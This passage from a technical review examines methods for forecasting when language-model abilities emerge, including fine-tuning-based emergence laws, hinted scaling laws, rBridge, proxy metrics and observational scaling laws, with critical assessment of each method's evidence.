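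Meng and colleagues examined whether a single ability is enough to describe progress on hard tasks, using results from METR, which rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. Success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 percentage points a year before September 2024 and by 37 a year afterwards. A Rasch model with one rising ability gives almost the same later rate, 39 points. A steady rise in ability can therefore look like a sudden shift of progress towards harder tasks, because it reaches one level of difficulty after another.

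The match was worse on the hardest tasks, those longer than four hours, where success rose by 21 points a year compared with the 13 given by the Rasch model. Newer models used better supporting software, which could explain some of that gap, so Meng and colleagues turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that models solve without such software. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only. Models of the ability estimated for those released since September 2024 would normally solve about 18% of the hard problems, but these models solved about 25%.

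## Can fine-tuning small models show when larger ones will succeed without it?

A small model that only guesses at a task when prompted may beat chance after fine-tuning on it. Snell and colleagues use this to forecast when larger models will succeed without fine-tuning. They fine-tune small models on different amounts of task data, measure how far each amount shifts the point at which models start to beat chance, and extrapolate to no fine-tuning. The method has worked for models trained with up to about 4 times as much compute as those used for the fit, but small changes in the data used for the fit can ruin the forecast.

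### Fine-tuning moves the emergence point

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the published checkpoints of OpenLLaMA V1, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss, along with the same checkpoints' few-shot scores. Both curves were flat and then rose, but the fine-tuned curve began to rise at a higher loss, so weaker models beat chance after fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on random fractions of the data, larger fractions made the rise begin at a higher loss.

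Models with the same loss but different sizes still behaved alike after fine-tuning, so a forecaster can use checkpoints from one small model's training run instead of training several models of increasing size.

On MMLU, giving five solved examples in the prompt instead of none did not move the emergence point. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains a short string of artificial input vectors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, although it raised the scores of models that already beat chance. But LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, moved the emergence point about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at its most restrictive setting.

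*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) provides independent evidence from 56 models by many developers. Among the models trained before November 2023, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10^22 FLOPs. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, roughly 17 times less compute. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after it. These results confirm that fine-tuning shifts emergence, and that more data shifts it further. The paper does not test whether the shift can be used to forecast when larger models will succeed without fine-tuning.

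### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues keep the hinge formula for the score, but let its elbow, the emergence point E, depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C.

This is the emergence law. The constants k, α and C come from the fit, and C is a loss here, not an amount of compute. Setting D to the number of solved examples in the few-shot prompt gives a forecast of the emergence point without fine-tuning. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) places this method in a wider family of methods that vary how much help a model receives and then predict its score without help.

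To forecast MMLU performance, for example, the researchers fine-tuned on the benchmark's test questions, because it has no proper training set, and measured scores on its separate validation questions. They took six checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, from 42 billion to 1 trillion training tokens. They fine-tuned each one on the full data and on two random samples at each of six smaller sizes, down to a sixteenth of the data. This produced 78 fine-tuned models, all from a single pretraining run.

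They fitted the hinge's base and slope and the constants k, α and C to all the scores at once, giving more weight to runs with little data because these are closest to the few-shot case. They also included the flat few-shot scores, which at least show that emergence has not happened yet. Another constant, Δ, raises the flat part of the curve for fine-tuned models, because these can learn trivial habits such as favoring common answers. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6%.

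Setting D to 5, to match the five solved examples in the MMLU prompt, gave a forecast emergence point of 1.855 nats. The actual point, based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models held out of the fit, was 1.814 nats.

The last step is a long extrapolation, from roughly 900 questions down to 5. Made-up constants of k = 0.00005, α = 4 and C = 1.85, with natural logarithms, show what it involves:

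| Fine-tuning examples | Emergence point with α = 4 (nats) | Emergence point on a straight line in log D (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 3,500 | 2.07 | 2.11 |
| 900 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.37 |

With α = 4, the curve is almost flat by 50 examples, where E is 1.86. This would explain why Snell and colleagues could set D to 1, or to ten times the number of prompt examples, without much effect on their forecasts. The curve in the last column has α = 1 and passes through the same points at 900 and 14,000 examples. The two curves differ by only 0.04 nats at 3,500 examples, but their forecasts differ by almost half a nat. The fine-tuning results therefore have to be precise enough to show how the curve bends.

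### Results on four tasks

Snell and colleagues repeated the procedure on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the law only to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, checked it against the two larger models, and counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point.

They then refitted the law without the latest checkpoints to see how far ahead the method works. The last column of the table compares the compute used for the first model past the emergence point with the compute used for the best model in the earliest successful fit. The other columns come from the fits that used every 3-billion-parameter checkpoint.

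| Task | Forecast (nats) | Actual | Error | 90% interval | Largest successful extrapolation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 |

All four forecasts succeeded by the 0.1-nat standard, but the true values for MMLU and CoLA fell outside their predicted intervals. Four cases are too few to judge calibration. The interval widths are also hard to trust because the sampling algorithm that produced them was unstable until the researchers adjusted a setting that affects the widths.

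The factor of 3.9 for GSM8K depends on disregarding one failure. The fit succeeded with checkpoints trained on up to 629 billion tokens (an error of 0.087 nats), failed with those up to 419 billion (0.110), and succeeded again with those up to 210 billion (0.044). Snell and colleagues count the earliest success and attribute the failure to noise, which is plausible because the miss was narrow. But a forecaster with checkpoints only up to 419 billion tokens would have had no reason to discard the newest one and trust the older ones. Counting only the unbroken run of successes, down to 629 billion tokens, gives a factor of about 1.3.

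That more cautious figure is also not a clean test of forecasting before emergence. Results from the larger models indicate that the last three checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model had already passed the GSM8K emergence point. Nobody could have known this at the time, because those checkpoints scored below 3%, and always guessing the most common answer scores nearly as well.

For comparison, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score, made after improvement had begun, reached 1,000 times ahead in compute.

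### What a forecast depends on

Snell and colleagues also tested how the forecasts changed when they altered the emergence law or left out some of the data. Replacing log(D) with D in the law generally made forecasts worse, while removing Δ made little difference. The choice of fine-tuning runs mattered much more. Leaving out the three smallest data sizes raised the error from 0.003 to 0.988 nats on CommonsenseQA and from 0.064 to 1.513 nats on CoLA. On MMLU, the fit held up without the smallest samples but missed by 1.017 nats without the two largest sizes.

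The forecasts also depended on which random samples were used for fine-tuning. The researchers had fine-tuned on two random samples at each data size. Forecasts based on one set of samples alone failed on three of the four tasks, with an error of 1.557 nats on CommonsenseQA, while forecasts based only on the other set succeeded on all four.

The most worrying result is on CommonsenseQA, where leaving out only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The 90% interval didn't reflect this error, since even its nearer end was 0.858 nats from the true value. Of the 72 refits in these tests, 26 missed by more than 0.1 nats. Many of the tests deliberately removed data to find what would make the method fail, so this is not an estimate of how often it fails in normal use. The results do show that forecasters should refit the law on several subsets of the data and distrust any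 forecast that changes a lot. Some fits stayed accurate with as few as three well-spaced checkpoints, so the amount of data needed varies greatly between tasks.

### How strict is 0.1 nats?

A gap of 0.1 nats can represent a large difference in compute. We can work out how large from Snell and colleagues' forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models.

The forecast concerned APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. With few-shot prompting, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The researchers fine-tuned all three models on subsets ranging from 1/256 of the training problems to the full set, and again found that more data moved the emergence point towards weaker models. The emergence law predicted few-shot emergence at a loss of 1.361 nats, roughly 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model.

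To turn this into a model size, Snell and colleagues took the losses of four LLaMA 2 models from a published graph and fitted a scaling law for a fixed 2 trillion training tokens. This gave an estimate of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Estimating the uncertainty by refitting to resampled data instead widened the range to 225–830 billion. Both ranges assume the scaling law is exact, though it has three constants and was fitted to only four data points. They could not check the forecast because Meta had released no larger model trained on the same data.

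On this scale, lowering the loss by 0.15 nats corresponds to going from 70 billion parameters to 325 billion, or 4.6 times the compute. The curve L = 0.5 + 1.51/N^0.097, with N in billions of parameters, closely reproduces both the four losses and the published conversion. On this curve, a loss 0.1 nats above the forecast corresponds to about 105 billion parameters, and a loss 0.1 nats below it to about 1.2 trillion. The forecast would count as a success if the ability emerged anywhere in that 11-fold range. A developer deciding whether the next model needs safeguards against an ability would want a much narrower range.

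The tolerance is also loose compared with the distances in the main experiments. The simplest forecast is that emergence will come just after the best available model, which here was the final 3-billion-parameter checkpoint. The published emergence points imply that this checkpoint had a loss between 1.83 and 1.98 nats. On MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, emergence came between 1.81 and 1.83 nats, so using the checkpoint's loss as the forecast would have missed by at most 0.17 nats, and possibly by less than 0.1. Snell and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their errors, which averaged 0.036 nats on the three tasks, are better evidence for the method than the fact that every forecast fell within the tolerance.

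### Choosing between two pretraining datasets

A developer could also use the method to choose training data without training a large model on each candidate dataset. Snell and colleagues tried this with OpenLLaMA V2, which differs from V1 mainly in its training text and tokenizer. They used loss on C4 instead of pretraining loss to put both series on the same scale.

Snell and colleagues used only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to forecast that MMLU scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.254 nats for V1 and 2.311 for V2. The actual values were 2.226 and 2.318, so they correctly predicted that the rise would start at a higher loss for V2. They take emergence at a higher loss as a sign that the V2 data are better.

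The true gap between the two was 0.092 nats, which is less than the tolerance for a single forecast, so two forecasts could both have counted as successes and still put the datasets in the wrong order. One correct comparison is therefore only weak support for this use. A higher emergence loss also does not necessarily mean less compute, because models trained on a dataset that has little in common with C4 may need more compute to reach any given C4 loss. A developer would have to convert both forecasts into FLOPs before choosing a dataset.

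### Software engineering

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025) applied the idea to SWE-bench, where models must fix reported problems in real software projects. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B on varying amounts of data. Fine-tuning raised success rates from 5% to as much as 44%. The fitted law explained 95% of the variation for Llama, with a typical error of 2.22, and 99% for Qwen, with a typical error of 1.02.

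These figures measure how well a curve fits the fine-tuned small models. To show that the method works, the study would need to report the error in predicting a larger model. It also includes only one model from each family, so it lacks the range of pretraining losses needed to locate an elbow. A success rate of 5% is already above chance on this task, where guessing scores about zero. The study does show that fine-tuning can greatly raise small models' scores on a realistic task. Snell and colleagues had raised doubts about this, warning that fine-tuning might be less effective for agents because they have to combine many skills.

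### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the emergence point. Snell and colleagues ask whether it brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that pretraining would have made later, and Berti and colleagues list the question as open. A prompted test can't settle it, because a model with a latent ability can get the same score as a model without it, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

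One proposal is to measure how much a model has to learn during fine-tuning. Just before training on each new example, one records the model's loss on it and subtracts the finished model's loss on fresh examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length. If the model already has the ability, the loss should fall after a few examples and the sum should stay small. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML paper, applied the measure to several model families. It found that bringing out an existing ability sometimes took only a single example, and that it took orders of magnitude less information than teaching an ability to a comparable level.

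Several findings suggest that fine-tuning partly reveals abilities the model already has. The most restricted form of LoRA shifts emergence almost as well as full fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. So few parameters can hardly store a new skill. *Amuro and Char* (2024), based on fine-tuning checkpoints of one small model, also concludes that some improvements from pretraining become visible only after fine-tuning.

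A model may fail a multiple-choice test because it hasn't learned the answer format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed one model through training. It became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 steps, but at multiple-choice questions about facts only after 99,000. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no clear advantage over older ones on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when the test compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. When they rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Fine-tuning every model on other multiple-choice questions removed the difference, so the older models seem to have lacked practice with the format more than knowledge.

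But Snell and colleagues' data suggest that fine-tuning does more than reveal abilities a model already has. If that were all it did, a handful of examples should move the emergence point nearly as far as it will go. In their experiments, the point kept moving as the data grew from hundreds of examples to thousands. Fine-tuning may well both reveal existing abilities and teach new ones, in proportions that differ between MMLU and tasks such as GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning.

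If fine-tuning mostly reveals an ability that small models already have, then fine-tuning them gives evidence about what larger models will do, and it makes sense to extrapolate to zero fine-tuning data. But the point at which the ability emerges in few-shot tests then depends heavily on how closely the pretraining data resembles the test. A developer who adds question-and-answer text to the next model's training data could make the ability emerge well before the forecast date.

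If fine-tuning mostly teaches models new abilities, its results are weaker evidence of what larger models will do without it. Suppose someone invents a cipher and fine-tunes small models to decode it. More examples would probably help, and stronger models would probably learn faster, so the scores might fit the emergence law well. The law would then give a loss at which models should decode the cipher without fine-tuning, even though no pretraining text had mentioned it. The formula always gives a finite value for E, and unless that value is below the lowest loss the scaling law allows, the forecaster will read it as a prediction that the ability will emerge. Snell and colleagues tested the method only on tasks where emergence had already happened, so their results can't show how often it predicts emergence that never happens.

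The law also assumes that models with the same loss respond the same way to fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that very long pretraining can make a model less responsive to it. The last OpenLLaMA checkpoint used in the fits had about 330 training tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 common in model ladders. If such checkpoints gain less from fine-tuning than a larger model with the same loss would, the fitted shift will be too small for the larger model.

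For some purposes, a developer does not need to extrapolate. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes briefly fine-tuning successive checkpoints to track their abilities. Scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 36% at the end of general pretraining to 74% after a further stage of training, although the last checkpoint had three passes through the fine-tuning data and the earlier ones had two. A safety team can test in the same way whether someone with access to a model's weights could bring out a dangerous ability now, even if the model never shows it when prompted.

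## Can hints or substitute measures give weak models a usable score?

A tester can give a weak model part of each solution as a hint, or measure something else on which weak models already differ. Unlike fine-tuning, neither method changes the model. In one series of models, a forecast using hints was within 3 percentage points of the actual score across a 1,000-fold gap in compute, although the models used for the fit scored at chance level. Substitute measures are better established for ranking models and datasets than for forecasting scores.

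### Three kinds of hint

van Adrichem and colleagues published hinted scaling laws in November 2026. Every test gets a hint level, H. At H = 0 the test is the original one, and a higher H means more help. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.4, the model sees the first 40% of it.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of the words. At H = 0.4, the model sees 40% of them.
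- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token that the weak model writes.

For the first two, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution, so that the model could not simply copy it.

Logit mixing works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The mixed score of a token is

s = z_model + H × z_teacher,

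where each z is a logit. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, and that the weak model scores the wrong one 3 points higher while the teacher scores the right one 6 points higher. With ordinary sampling, the weak model alone picks the right token 5% of the time. At H = 0.5 the two preferences cancel and the figure is 50%, and at H = 1 it is 95%.

The main experiments used Marin's open Delphi ladder, a series of models trained at twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. Without hints, the models' scores on GSM8K stayed at chance until about 10^22 FLOPs. With half of the solution's words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%. Truncation helped much less. Models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the entire solution except the answer.

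### Trading help for scale

A weak model fails a long problem because it can go wrong in many places. A larger model gets past more of them unaided, and a hint removes some of them, so help and scale plausibly raise the score in similar ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues found support for this when they plotted hint level against scale. The points of equal accuracy lay on roughly parallel diagonal lines, so a given amount of extra hint had about the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor everywhere on the graph.

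Their joint law expresses this as

score = max(F, B + (A − B)σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or parameter count. F is the flat score before emergence, and B and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve. Raising the hint level H by one unit has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in scale. The forecaster fits all six constants to small models at every hint level, then sets H to 0 and C to the target model's value.

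In a made-up example, F and B are 0, A is 1, and the expression inside σ is 2C + 8H − 47. Giving the model a quarter of the solution as a hint then has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | H = 0 | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 10^20 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% | 73% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

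Without hints, the first two models would both score about zero. Their scores with hints show how much compute a hint can replace. The 10^20 FLOP model scores 27% when given three quarters of the solution. That hint helps as much as three tenfold increases in compute, so a 10^23 FLOP model should score 27% with no hint.

The forecast assumes that the exchange rate stays the same at low hint levels. Weak models can't be used to test this because they still score close to zero at those levels. If the first quarter of the solution were worth only half as much as each of the other quarters, unhinted models would reach 27% at about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs instead. Snell and colleagues' emergence law has a similar weakness because it extrapolates to the case of no fine-tuning.

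### Results on the Delphi ladder

Logit mixing gave the best forecasts. Fitted only to models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, the joint law predicted the 10^23-FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10^22 FLOPs. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain these errors, because most compute budgets had about 49,000 unhinted answers. A two-step forecast through loss, fitted only to the smaller models, predicted almost zero and missed by 16 to 24 points.

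The researchers repeated the hinted forecast with nine different sets of small models. The mean error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the biggest model in the fit had 0.03% of the target's compute. The fine-tuning method has worked only over much smaller gaps in compute.

These results depend on training each small model more than once. Delphi originally had one run for most compute budgets, and van Adrichem and colleagues added runs until every budget below the largest had three, each with a different random seed. With only the original seeds, the mean error was 10.2 points, so a developer with a single run per size should expect much worse forecasts. The extra runs take little compute, since three at 10^20 FLOPs together use 0.3% of the target's compute.

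This evidence comes from one ladder, one benchmark and one target model, which was trained only once. The nine forecasts all concern the same score, so they are not nine independent successes. The researchers could also measure the target while developing the method, and they piloted other ways of using a teacher. A preregistered forecast on a second ladder would be much stronger evidence.

### Results on released model families

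Truncation and masking need no teacher, so the researchers also tried them on finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and Google's Gemma-3 family. They tested the models on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. They fitted one law for each kind of hint and averaged the two forecasts.

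Across these families and Delphi, the median error fell from 21 points for the ordinary sigmoid to 4.3 with hints. In the main comparisons, the averaged forecast was closer for the largest model in 17 of 19 cases. Averaging helps because the errors can cancel. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts well below the true score when the compute gap exceeded a factor of 10, and truncation alone gave forecasts well above it.

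The ordinary sigmoid was sometimes a very weak baseline. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3.0 points. But the sigmoid was fitted to only ten unhinted attempts per model at each of 60 problems, few enough to expect about one correct answer from the smaller model and four from the larger. In a separate experiment with 4,096 attempts per problem, the same two models scored 0.175% and 0.665%. A sigmoid through those scores would predict about 22% for the 32-billion-parameter model, an error of roughly 10 points instead of 88. The hinted forecast was still more accurate, but much of its advantage came from the sigmoid being fitted to too few attempts.

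### When easier questions carry no information

Some ways of making a test easier are useless for forecasting. Suppose a tester replaces the model's answer with the correct one a fraction H of the time. The score becomes

score(H) = H + (1 − H) × score(0).

Every model that scores zero without the hint scores exactly H with it, so the hinted score can't distinguish a model close to success from one far from it. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that if the hinted score depends only on H and the unhinted score, no forecast based on hinted scores can beat the best forecast based on unhinted ones. A useful hint is one that more capable models use better.

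They also treated repeated sampling, the idea behind PassUntil, as a kind of hint, with each unit of H doubling the number of attempts. Repeated sampling generally improved on the ordinary sigmoid but did worse than the average of masking and truncation.

### Solutions, teachers and missing failures

As tested, all three kinds of hint need a correct solution to every problem. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, much stronger models wrote the solutions. The researchers kept only 176 of the exam's 2,500 questions, partly because they needed a correct generated solution for each one. A frontier developer may have no stronger model to use, and would then need people to write the solutions.

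Logit mixing also needs a teacher with the same token vocabulary as the weak models. For Delphi, the teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given the reference solution in its prompt. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens using roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOPs, more training compute than the target had. The most accurate forecasts were therefore made when a stronger model already existed.

Forecasts were worse when van Adrichem and colleagues used the second-largest model of each released family as the teacher. On Qwen2.5, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level, because they were less confident and the teacher's choice of token overrode theirs more often. At H = 1, when the teacher and the tested model disagreed about the most likely token, the teacher's choice prevailed 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% of the time with the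 7-billion one. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely removed the problem and cut the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the failure.

Delphi is also the only model family in the study that uses the same training recipe at every size. The released families may differ in training from one size to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether an error comes from the method or the models.

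The most important gap is that the main comparison doesn't test for false alarms, where the method predicts an ability that never emerges. It excludes any family in which every model scored zero without hints, on the grounds that prediction would be trivial, but it is trivial only for someone who already knows the result. A law that predicted 20% for such a family would be badly wrong, and the comparison would miss the error. Qwen2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam comes close to such a case, since its six models score between 2.1% and 3.2% with no clear upward trend. An appendix plots forecasts for it but doesn't report their errors. Until someone tests the method on abilities that fail to emerge, a forecast of emergence based on hints is hard to interpret.

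### Ranking is easier than forecasting a score

A measure can rank ten models correctly without predicting whether the best one will score 5% or 50%. The ranking is enough for a developer who only needs to know which of two datasets will produce the better model, but a developer planning safeguards needs to know how good the model will be.

Hints also help rank weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that, for seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as well as five unhinted attempts. For seven models with similarly low scores on Humanity's Last Exam, one hinted attempt ranked them about as well as six unhinted attempts.

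They also ranked the models by their loss on the reference solutions, which requires no sampling. They scored each ranking by the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Loss scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, no better than chance. These models came from several developers, and loss on a solution is a more useful guide when the models share a training recipe, the case rBridge addresses.

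### rBridge: loss on a stronger model's reasoning

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, measured how well a small model predicts a stronger model's written reasoning. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o solve each problem step by step, then calculated the small model's loss on every token of the reasoning, without the final answer. The measure, rBridge, is the average of

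w_i × (−log p_i),

where p_i is the probability that the small model gives to token i. The weight w_i depends on how confident GPT-4o was in that token, rescaled so that the least certain token counts for 0 and the most certain for 1. The aim is to emphasize steps that the solution requires over arbitrary choices of wording.

The rBridge study compared a 1-billion-parameter model with models of 13 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, at up to 15 checkpoints between 250 billion and 3.75 trillion tokens. The tests were GSM8K, MATH500, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, HumanEval and the science questions of MMLU-Pro. For each test, the study fitted a curve to predict the large model's score from the small model's rBridge value after the same number of tokens, then checked it on checkpoints left out of the fit. The mean error was 1.4 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and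 1.5 for the 32-billion one. Using the small model's own accuracy as the predictor gave mean errors of 3.7 and 19.8 points.

This result shows that the small model's loss and the large model's accuracy move together during training. It does not forecast the accuracy of a model that nobody has trained, because the curve was fitted to the large model's own scores. The token weights matter little. With all tokens weighted equally, the error for the 13-billion-parameter model was 1.5 points, so most of the benefit comes from using the stronger model's reasoning.

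Koh and colleagues ran a harder test by fitting the curve on one dataset and applying it to another. They fitted it to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then trained new models of both sizes on 1 trillion tokens of different text and used the smaller model's rBridge values to predict the larger model's scores.

| Test | 7B score, first dataset | 7B score, second dataset | Forecast for second dataset | Error (points) |
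|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 0.04 |
| MATH500 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9% | 51.5% | 52.3% | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 10.2% | 9.6% | 8.2% | 1.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 9.7 |

rBridge's mean error was 2.5 points, half the 5.0 points from reusing the first dataset's scores. It ranked the two datasets correctly on all five tests, but on CommonsenseQA, where the choice of data mattered most, it predicted a 6-point drop when the actual drop was 16 points. The MMLU-Pro result is weak evidence about emergence, because those questions have up to ten options and both 7B models scored at about chance level. The extrapolation was also short, since the larger model had only seven times the compute of the smaller one. The curve again required a model of the target's size.

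rBridge does best as a cheap way to rank data. Koh and colleagues used models with 3.7 to 98 million parameters to predict which of 25 datasets would produce better 1.2-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. They ordered up to 80.8% of the pairs correctly, where a coin toss would get 50%. To match rBridge's accuracy, the best alternative needed at least 100 times as much compute.

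### Proxy metrics: eighty measures from one reading

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea beyond loss. The researchers run the model on an expert's solution and record ten quantities at each token, such as how uncertain the model is or whether it ranks the expert's token among its five most probable choices. They average each quantity in eight ways, for example by giving rare tokens more weight, which produces 80 proxy metrics. Unlike rBridge, these metrics don't require the expert's token probabilities, so a person can write the solutions.

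The first experiment was to predict how 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters would rank on six hard tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The researchers used scores on four tests to learn how to combine the metrics, then predicted the rankings on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 means identical order, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge. The combination had to be learned from other models' benchmark scores, and no single metric worked best everywhere.

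Patel and colleagues also ranked the 25 datasets Koh and colleagues had used, this time by average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Their best metric ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

Their only forecast of benchmark scores used one training run, that of the open model OLMo-3-7B. On the same kind of multiple-choice test, they fitted accuracy to a proxy metric over the first 80,000 training steps, then predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The mean error was 2.4 points with the proxy, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. The proxy gave the most accurate forecast on five of the ten tests.

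The comparison appears to use the proxy's measured value at the final checkpoint, which a real forecast would have to extrapolate. Patel and colleagues separately extrapolated the proxy on the six harder tests, over about a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of the metric's range. But they did not convert the extrapolated values into scores, and they acknowledge they have not shown that accuracy on hard reasoning tests can be extrapolated. Hinted scores require no conversion, because they are already accuracies and the same law continues down to H = 0.

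### Proxy tasks: other tests in place of the target

A forecaster can also use easier tests whose scores tend to correlate with the target ability, rather than a new measure on the same problems. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried this for tool use in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, with the T-Eval benchmark as their measure. They compared 17 chat models' scores on T-Eval and 42 other tests to find the tests most closely related to T-Eval. They then trained eight small models and preferred tests whose scores varied more between training datasets than between random seeds. The final set had six tests, mostly of Chinese reading, idioms and logical inference.

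The researchers ranked five larger models early in training by a weighted average of their scores on the six proxy tasks, then compared the order with T-Eval scores after fine-tuning. Only 1 of the 10 pairs was in the wrong order, compared with 4 when they ranked by training perplexity, a measure derived from loss. However, six of the pairs compared a model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens with one trained on 500 billion, which should be easy to order. Of the four closer pairs, the ranking was correct for three. When the researchers used only base models, both to choose the tasks and to make the prediction, 4 of the 10 pairs were in the wrong order, the same number as with perplexity.

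The weights are also doubtful. For OCNLI, one of the six tests, the paper reports a ratio of data variation to seed variation of 0.88, which would make the test mostly noise, but the paper's own scores give a ratio of about 31. On CMMLU, another of the six, all five larger models scored about 25%, which is chance level for four-option questions, so this test could contribute almost nothing to the ranking.

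Koh and colleagues tested the general approach with models of 98 million and 1.2 billion parameters and found that predicting one benchmark from another was, on average, less accurate and noisier than using the same benchmark at both sizes. Zhang and colleagues give no formula for converting the weighted average into a T-Eval score. Their five models averaged between 45 and 48 on the proxy tasks and scored between 15 and 24 on T-Eval, so the method ranks models but does not forecast when tool use will emerge.

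## Can existing models from many developers replace a purpose-built series?

Developers have published hundreds of language models along with their test scores, so a forecaster can study scaling without training any models. These models are a good basis for estimating how an existing model will score on a test it has not been run on. They are much less useful for forecasting when an ability will first appear, because the forecasts are usually fitted to data that include some models that already have it.

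### How observational scaling laws work

Models from different developers don't fit one scaling law, because the same compute produces different levels of ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto) replaces compute with a measure of ability based on standard test scores. The paper collects results for about 100 public models. Its main analysis uses 77 base models from 21 families, scored on eight benchmarks including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

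A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so eight scores contain a lot of repetition. Principal component analysis finds a few weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum captured nearly 80% of it, and the first three about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. The whole method is

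S = γB,

S = θ_f log C + ν_f,

Y = σ(β·S + α), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

B is the list of a model's benchmark scores, and γ is the set of weights that turn them into three capability scores, S. C is training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. Y is the score on the target task, and the constants α and β in its equation are the same for every family. Within each family, the first capability score rose almost linearly with log compute, which explained more than 90% of its variation.

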